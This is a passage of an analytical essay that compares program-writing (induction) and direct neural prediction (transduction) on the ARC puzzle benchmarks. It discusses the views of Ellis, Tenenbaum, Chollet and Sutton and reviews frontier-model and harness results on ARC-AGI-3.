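Li and colleagues took this as a sign that smarter search would help. Yet in their discussion they call cleverer neural program search "unlikely to be fruitful", which is hard to reconcile with the first remark. Perhaps they meant that better search would raise induction's score but still not let it solve the puzzles that suit transduction.

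### Which puzzles suit which method

To see what those puzzles have in common, Li and colleagues used ConceptARC, a set of ARC-style puzzles that each illustrate a single concept. Programs did best on concepts such as counting, while direct prediction did better on perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical. Direct prediction also did better overall, probably because programs can't benefit from combining concepts when each puzzle has only one.

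*Exactness at Inference* (2026) attributes the programs' strength to the fact that rules combine well only if each computes exactly what it should, whereas errors build up when approximations are chained. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a chain of 10 steps is right about 90% of the time and a chain of 50 only about 61%. This explanation fits the results of the 2024 experiment, but it is an interpretation of them, not a new test.

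The ensemble scored close to the average person but solved different puzzles. When Li and colleagues sorted the puzzles by how hard people find them, all their models beat people on the hardest fifth and did worse than people on the easiest fifth. People designed these puzzles, but the models trained on synthetic ones generated from simple Python programs, and some rules are evidently easy to write in Python but hard for a person to see. This counts against treating the score as evidence of human-like learning, the subject of Ellis's original argument.

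### What Li and colleagues concluded

Li and colleagues concluded that explicit programs and neural predictions aren't enough, either alone or side by side. They want the two intertwined, for instance in programs whose basic operations are neural networks pretrained on core ideas such as objects. This is close to the neurosymbolic programs that Chaudhuri, Ellis and their co-authors described in 2021. Li and colleagues acknowledge that how to build this at scale remains an open question. Their experiment supports the claim that each method missed puzzles the other could solve. They didn't try intertwining the methods, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether that would do better.

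Many psychologists divide human thinking into fast intuition and slow deliberation. Li and colleagues tentatively suggest that this split may come from the problems themselves rather than from how brains happen to work, since two copies of the same network also specialised when one had to write programs and the other had to answer directly. I find the idea attractive, but the division did not emerge from training alone, because the experimenters imposed the two kinds of output.

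Their advice on programming languages departs from Ellis's earlier work. A domain-specific language can rule out programs that an open-ended problem needs, so they prefer ordinary Python with a domain-specific *library* of ready-made functions that a program may use or ignore. Their library included functions for finding objects, filling areas and detecting symmetry.

In the Bayesian account, a restricted language helps a learner generalise because the right idea is short in that language. A learner with all of Python available loses this help and needs another way to favour good programs, which here came from the network's training. Li and colleagues didn't run the same learner with a restricted language, so the advice rests more on argument than on measurement. Scores at the time didn't settle the question either, as Chollet and colleagues reported that brute-force search in restricted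 languages and program synthesis guided by deep learning both scored around 40% on ARC with comparable computing budgets.

### Objections

Li and colleagues point out that the two methods should, in theory, give the same answers with unlimited training data, because networks of this kind can approximate any function. The difference they found therefore comes from limited training, and it might shrink as models grow.

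Their totals are consistent with this. In the first row of the table, the two scores add up to 24.57% and the ensemble reached 19.5%, so the overlap between the methods is at most about 5% of the puzzles, less than half of what either solved. In the 400,000-puzzle version, the same calculation allows an overlap of up to 24%, which would be well over half of what either solved. These are only upper limits, so they don't show that the methods became more alike, but the finding that they solve "mostly different puzzles" is about the smaller models.

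The study also used only ARC and its relative ConceptARC. Li and colleagues reply that ARC covers so many concepts that it amounts to many datasets in one. That is partly fair, but all of those concepts appear as small coloured grids with exact rules. There is also reason to expect different results elsewhere. RobustFill, a 2017 study of program synthesis, found induction simply better, and Li and colleagues attribute their different result to the richer range of functions in ARC.

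Training on 400,000 synthetic puzzles seems to conflict with the purpose of a test of learning from a few examples. Li and colleagues answer that the real training data is the 160 hand-written programs, and that the synthetic puzzles are like the practice problems DreamCoder generates in its dreaming phase. They call the method sample-efficient but not compute-efficient.

I think this reply is only partly right. It leaves out what the language models already knew, which mattered. Having GPT-4 write the descriptions raised induction from 11% to 19% with no new hand-written programs. The reply also doesn't quite fit the headline score, because the 100,000 transduction-only examples came from ReARC, a separate collection of hand-written programs covering all 400 public training puzzles. The best ensemble trained without that collection in its main training set scored 43.25%. People had to write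 down the relevant knowledge first, and as Li and colleagues say, their system doesn't get better at learning by solving puzzles, which DreamCoder did.

### Does later work still find them complementary?

Later evidence mostly supports this finding, though few later comparisons are as well controlled. Li and colleagues won first prize for papers in the 2024 ARC competition. The competition's organisers reported that the best entries using only explicit programs or only direct neural prediction scored around 40%, and that all the top scores came from combining the two.

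The best evidence for direct neural prediction comes from two vision models. Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, treated each puzzle as an image to transform. Their network had 18 million parameters and used test-time training. It scored 54.5% on the original ARC, and an ensemble reached 60.4%, above the 56.75% that Li and colleagues got by combining both methods. Liu and Shang (2026), in *RoSeViT*, raised this to 62.6%. Hand-written programs still supplied much of the training data, again through ReARC, but neither model wrote or ran a program to find the answer.

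A system can match the average person's score on the original ARC by direct prediction alone. Much of the gain came from building in facts about images, such as that a shape stays the same when it moves or changes size. Together these additions raised the score by 27.7 points. The 2024 verdict on direct prediction therefore looks too pessimistic, at least about better-designed networks. Hu and colleagues didn't combine their model with a program writer, so their result leaves open whether programs would add anything.

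Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) surveyed 82 approaches in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* and found that scores often vary more within a method than between methods. They also say pure transduction reaches at most about 40%, but this limit depends on how they classify the systems. Their table lists one system at 71.6% under a separate category, test-time adaptation, and another at 80% under transduction itself.

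In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, Land (2026) had frontier models attempt the same puzzles from the harder second edition of ARC using text, images and code. On 130 test grids where he ran every solver, code solved 18 that text missed, and text solved 7 that code missed. Code was the only method to solve 7 of the grids, images the only method to solve 6, and text the only method to solve 2. Seven of ten image attempts solved a puzzle that required magnifying a small region, while all eleven code attempts failed. Only code could solve another puzzle, which involved tracing a boundary.

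This resembles the division of labour seen in 2024, now in much stronger models. But the text solvers reasoned in words before answering, so they may have worked out an explicit rule without writing it as code. The code solvers also had eleven attempts per grid, while the text solvers had eight.

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger combined purer examples of each type. Their symbolic solver, which writes programs and contains no neural network, scored 13.33% on the second edition's public puzzles. Combined with the neural system that had won the 2025 competition with 24.03%, it reached 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard. The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Still, the symbolic solver, though fairly weak, seems to have found answers that the strong neural system missed.

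Outside the original ARC, *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (Lee, Koo and colleagues, 2025) lets the two methods interact instead of keeping one as a fallback. The system writes many programs and keeps those that fit the examples. It then looks for a new input on which the remaining programs give different outputs, has a language model choose the output that looks right, and discards every program that gave a different one. It repeats this until the remaining programs give the same output on every input. The system chooses inputs that will eliminate many programs whichever output the language model picks, much as the Zendo model chose informative experiments.

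Using a language model to choose among the outputs of candidate programs beat both purely inductive and purely transductive methods on four benchmarks, covering text editing, Python programming, one-dimensional ARC puzzles and simulated grid worlds. Testing on all four also partly addresses the worry about relying on one benchmark. The method is a modest version of the intertwining that Li and colleagues called for, since the model does not generate answers of its own. For tasks like these, direct prediction helped most in choosing between programs.

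## Ellis, Tenenbaum, Chollet and the advocates of scale

Ellis shares much of his argument with two better-known researchers. Tenenbaum, his former adviser, also thinks that people reason with something like programs, and Chollet wants machines that write programs to solve problems they have never seen. Advocates of scale expect a large network to acquire whatever structure it needs, given enough data and computation. The two sides disagree about what form knowledge takes, what neural networks should do, and whether more data and computation will be enough.

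### What form knowledge takes

In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) argues that thought comes before language. A mouse has a brain about a thousand times smaller than a person's and no text to learn from, yet it can work out how to move and handle objects in places it has never been. Infants also reason about the world before they can talk. Tenenbaum thinks brains come equipped to model the world, predict what actions will do, and choose the ones likely to turn out well. He calls developing intelligence from this starting point "growing up". The alternative, "scaling up", is to start with a simple pattern-learner and hope that everything else will emerge from data.

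He writes such models as probabilistic programs, in which some quantities are random, so running a program many times gives a range of outcomes. One takes a picture of stacked blocks, reconstructs the scene in three dimensions, and simulates the next few moments with the rough physics of a video game. Its predictions about which towers will fall closely match people's. It can also estimate, without further training, whether bumping the table would knock off more red blocks or more yellow ones.

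Here the program is already given, and the reasoning is about what is likely to be true inside it. Ellis's learner usually has to find the program first. An example based on Tenenbaum's canoe races, with invented numbers, illustrates reasoning inside a given program. Suppose every paddler is either weak (strength 1) or strong (strength 2) with equal probability, the pair with the higher total wins, and a coin toss settles ties. If Sam and Kay beat Val and Gale, the probability that Sam is strong rises from 50% to 69%. If Kay was half asleep and contributed nothing, it rises to 100%, because a weak Sam paddling alone would lose even to two weak opponents.

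Ellis and Tenenbaum also seem to disagree about language. In Ellis's 2023 model, each hypothesis is an English sentence. In the first of the two approaches Tenenbaum describes, English is used to communicate thoughts, and a language model translates it into probabilistic code, in which the reasoning takes place. Taken literally, Ellis's model can't describe how an infant or a mouse thinks, because neither has sentences to think in.

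In practice, the gap between Ellis and Tenenbaum is small. Tenenbaum's second approach drafts its assumptions in English before turning them into code. He and Ellis still publish together, and the mental programs in their 2026 paper combine English with code. The remaining question is what infants start with. Ellis's Number Game results offer little evidence on this, though they suggest that language shapes which concepts adults find natural.

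Chollet is less concerned with how people think. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), on which he is the benchmark designer, defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A machine that did this without thinking at all like a human would meet the definition, but it wouldn't support Ellis's or Tenenbaum's account of the mind. Still, Chollet's foundation thinks of tasks in terms of programs. It considered two of its games too alike if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. DreamCoder used much the same idea when it looked for shared code worth saving.

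The best-known statement of the opposing view is "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that the contents of minds are too complicated for researchers to write down, and that researchers should instead build methods that can discover that complexity. On this view, researchers should not decide whether knowledge takes the form of programs.

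### What neural networks are for

In Ellis's systems, a network proposes programs and other components test them. Tenenbaum also uses language models as a kind of memory. In the canoe-race experiments, the system first translates statements such as "Val and Gale lost to Sam and Kay" into fragments of code. The language model then supplies relevant background in English, such as the assumption that stronger athletes probably try harder. The system turns these assumptions into a small program for this one problem and uses probabilistic inference to answer the question.

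To test whether the system could handle surprises, the researchers asked one group of people to invent complications, such as an energy drink taking effect or a competitor racing with a stomach virus. They gave these to another group and to the system. The system's judgements were much closer to people's than those of a language model reasoning in words alone. Tenenbaum calls the work preliminary. He also concedes that wherever models of this general kind predict people well, cognitive scientists wrote at least part of the code, and he asks how such code could get into a person's head. DreamCoder, which he co-wrote, was an early attempt to answer that question.

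Chollet favours programs because of how networks learn. Gradient descent, the standard training method, makes many small changes to a network's numbers, each of which slightly reduces its error. This works well when a slightly wrong setting gives a slightly wrong answer, as in recognising faces. But changing one symbol in a sorting program can make it useless, and there may be no path of small improvements from a program that fails to one that sorts every list. Chollet expects a network trained this way to end up with approximations that hold near its training data. He therefore wants a discrete search for programs, guided by deep learning. This is the aim of Ndea, the laboratory he founded with Mike Knoop, and it is very close to what DreamCoder did.

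Chollet's argument is more persuasive about storing an algorithm in a network's weights than about having the network write one. Gradient descent may be bad at finding weights that sort lists perfectly but good at finding weights that write a correct sorting program in Python, as language models do. Chollet can accept this, since he asked for a network that suggests programs, but he then has no reason to think the network needs a specially designed search around it.

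Advocates of scale want the network to do as much of the work as possible, including deciding when to use code.

### Whether more data and computation will be enough

Sutton's essay draws on the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers built in their own understanding of the problem, which helped at first. Methods that relied on growing amounts of computation later outperformed this approach by a wide margin. He names two such methods, search and learning.

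Sutton's argument allows searching for programs. He objects to hand-built knowledge, which puts him in direct conflict with Ellis, because Ellis and his DreamCoder co-authors recommended building in more of it. Sutton doesn't claim in the essay that language models are the answer, and he has since criticised them for learning from human text instead of from their own experience.

Tenenbaum thinks scaling is a bet worth making "if you have a trillion dollars", but doubts that it will lead to human-like intelligence, because progress has been uneven. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the AIME, a hard mathematics contest for high-school students, but less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders. These scores are evidence about GPT-5.2, which is now a year old. The ARC benchmarks cover a longer period.

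For several years, results on ARC favoured the critics. Scores on ARC-AGI-1, the original puzzle set, hardly rose as developers trained ever larger language models. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, training ordinary language models on more data had failed, while letting models reason at length before answering had succeeded. Critics of the first approach were right about ARC, but the second is also a form of scaling, because it spends more computation on each problem.

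ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, was meant to require longer chains of reasoning. Its puzzles take people about five minutes on average, compared with 30 seconds for the originals. The best competition entry scored 24% in 2025. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% a year later and that the winner scored 91.25%.

The foundation suspected that frontier models had a hidden advantage on both sets. When it tested Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used ARC's standard numbering of colours, which the prompt had not mentioned. A developer can also generate millions of similar puzzles, have a model solve them, and train on the solutions that pass a check. High scores might then reflect practice more than the ability to learn something new.

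The response was ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that each show a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The games give no rules or goal, so players have to experiment. Ellis and Zenna Tavares, of the research institute Basis, planned similar interactive tests under the name Project MARA.

The score for each level is the square of the ratio of the human baseline to the player's number of actions, with a cap for players who beat the baseline. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline therefore earns 25%. Later levels count for more, so finishing only the first level of a five-level game earns at most a fifteenth of the total, or 6.7%. A model that scores 0.5% could therefore seldom finish even the introductory level efficiently.

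That is where the frontier models started in March 2026:

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

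A harness is the software around a model that controls what information the model receives and retains. The standard harness lets the model select notes to carry forward. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The scores through September are for 55 games that the foundation keeps off the web.

The early failures seemed to support Ellis. ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The most common problem was that a model identified what an action did but didn't work out what this implied for the game. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 identified that one button rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but never combined the two into a plan for copying the target picture. Models also mistook new games for Tetris, Frogger or Pong. These are failures to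 build a world model, and an obvious remedy is to make the agent write one down and test it.

Then GPT-6 Astra did well without that remedy. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels when run with the provider adapter. The foundation admits that it had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines. The adapter made a large difference, apparently mainly by providing memory. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and 35.2% without it.

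ARC Prize does not describe a tool for running code in either set-up, though a developer could run tools behind its own interface without the testers seeing them. Unless OpenAI did so, pure deep learning achieved these scores, and they are the best evidence yet that it can learn unfamiliar rules from little experience of a task.

Yet Astra's notes are symbolic. It invented a shorthand for each game, with entries such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for the player's state and lists of ordered steps for its plans. Only the network read this notation, and no interpreter ran it. Ellis could point out that explicit symbols were useful to the model, which supports his view of the form knowledge takes. But as the advocates of scale had predicted, nobody had to give the model a language or a method for searching for programs.

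Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra had also trained on a large share of the world's text, which the testers had not. The games have fixed, deterministic rules, which makes them much tidier than most of what people learn. For this reason, ARC Prize says that Astra's result is not proof of artificial general intelligence. It is now working on ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether AI can come up with new ideas. Critics may call this moving the goalposts. The foundation had said from the start of ARC-AGI-3 that it would keep measuring whatever gap remained, but it has now had to move on from three versions of the test, each time after the gap it had chosen to measure closed.

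### Who gets the credit when a model writes code?

Many of the strongest ARC systems of 2026 write and run programs. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) had GPT-5.5 write a Python simulator of each game, check it against all observations so far, simplify it, and plan with it. The agent scored 58.12% on the 25 public games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to raise GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the same games from 13.33% to 95.35%.

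These gains are large, but scores on the public games overstate how well such systems work. The public games are easier than the hidden ones, and anyone designing a harness can study them first. Zeng and colleagues also used a stronger setting to rerun the games on which their system scored below 80, and kept the better result. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a harness that transferred badly. Built by researchers who had seen only three games, it raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

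Competition entries have to work on games their designers haven't seen. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, ran a compressed open-source language model with no internet access. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, several agents wrote and tested programs independently, another reviewed their answers, and the system scored 87.22%. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, the agent kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, and scored 75.56% using a single graphics processor. These results show that a fairly small system can score well when it can keep notes and write and run programs, but not how much the programs contributed, because Frieder credits many design and training choices together.

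An agent that builds, runs and corrects a program is not pure deep learning under the definition used so far. This classification does not settle which side predicted such an agent.

An advocate of scale would say that the network does nearly everything that Ellis once designed by hand. It chooses the language, proposes the hypothesis, writes the code, reads the error message and decides what to try next. The Python interpreter is a general tool that long predates this work. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code in a separate test, the model wrote its own map readers, planners and search algorithms, and a script to compare its predictions with what happened. The benefit from outside software may also be temporary. The foundation expects the best general ideas from harnesses to end up inside the models, as happened with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol needed an elaborate program-writing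 harness to get above 95% on the public games, and two months later Astra scored higher on harder ones with only an improved memory.

A defender of neurosymbolic AI can also reasonably answer that running code avoids the small errors that can build up and spoil a network's long chains of reasoning. The agent finds out when its simulator contradicts something that happened. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that replaying past actions tests a world model only on what the agent has already seen, but the agent could not run even this test without explicit code.

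The defender can also point to how developers train reasoning models. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says that these models automate a field well when they know enough about it and the field has an exact test of correctness. In programming and formal mathematics, that test is usually a piece of symbolic software, such as a compiler or a proof checker. If so, some of the apparent success of scale came from checking networks' answers against exact symbolic rules during training. A model that answers without running any code may still have gained its skill from millions of programs run during its training.

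Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. If a model sends Lean one attempt after another and uses the errors to find the next, the search is neurosymbolic in much the same way as DreamCoder's, with a far better proposer. If the model finds a complete proof and someone translates it into Lean afterwards, the network made the discovery and Lean only verified it. "Checked in Lean" could describe either case. Faisal reports that the organisers of ARC Prize cite the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude as a sign that AI can work through open problems once people have formalised them. The example shows how far frontier models have come, but it can't be counted as evidence for either side without knowing what Claude checked along the way.

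Code-writing agents are evidence for Ellis's view that explicit, testable hypotheses are valuable, and for Sutton's view of how a machine should acquire the ability to write them. Ellis had already moved some way towards Sutton when he replaced his custom languages with English, Python and a pretrained model. They still differ on whether designers should add an explicit method for weighing hypotheses. Running the same model on the same unseen tasks with and without such a method would test this. For the result to favour Ellis, the method's advantage would have to persist as models improve. ARC-AGI-3 leaves almost no room to measure that advantage, because Astra already scores close to 100%.
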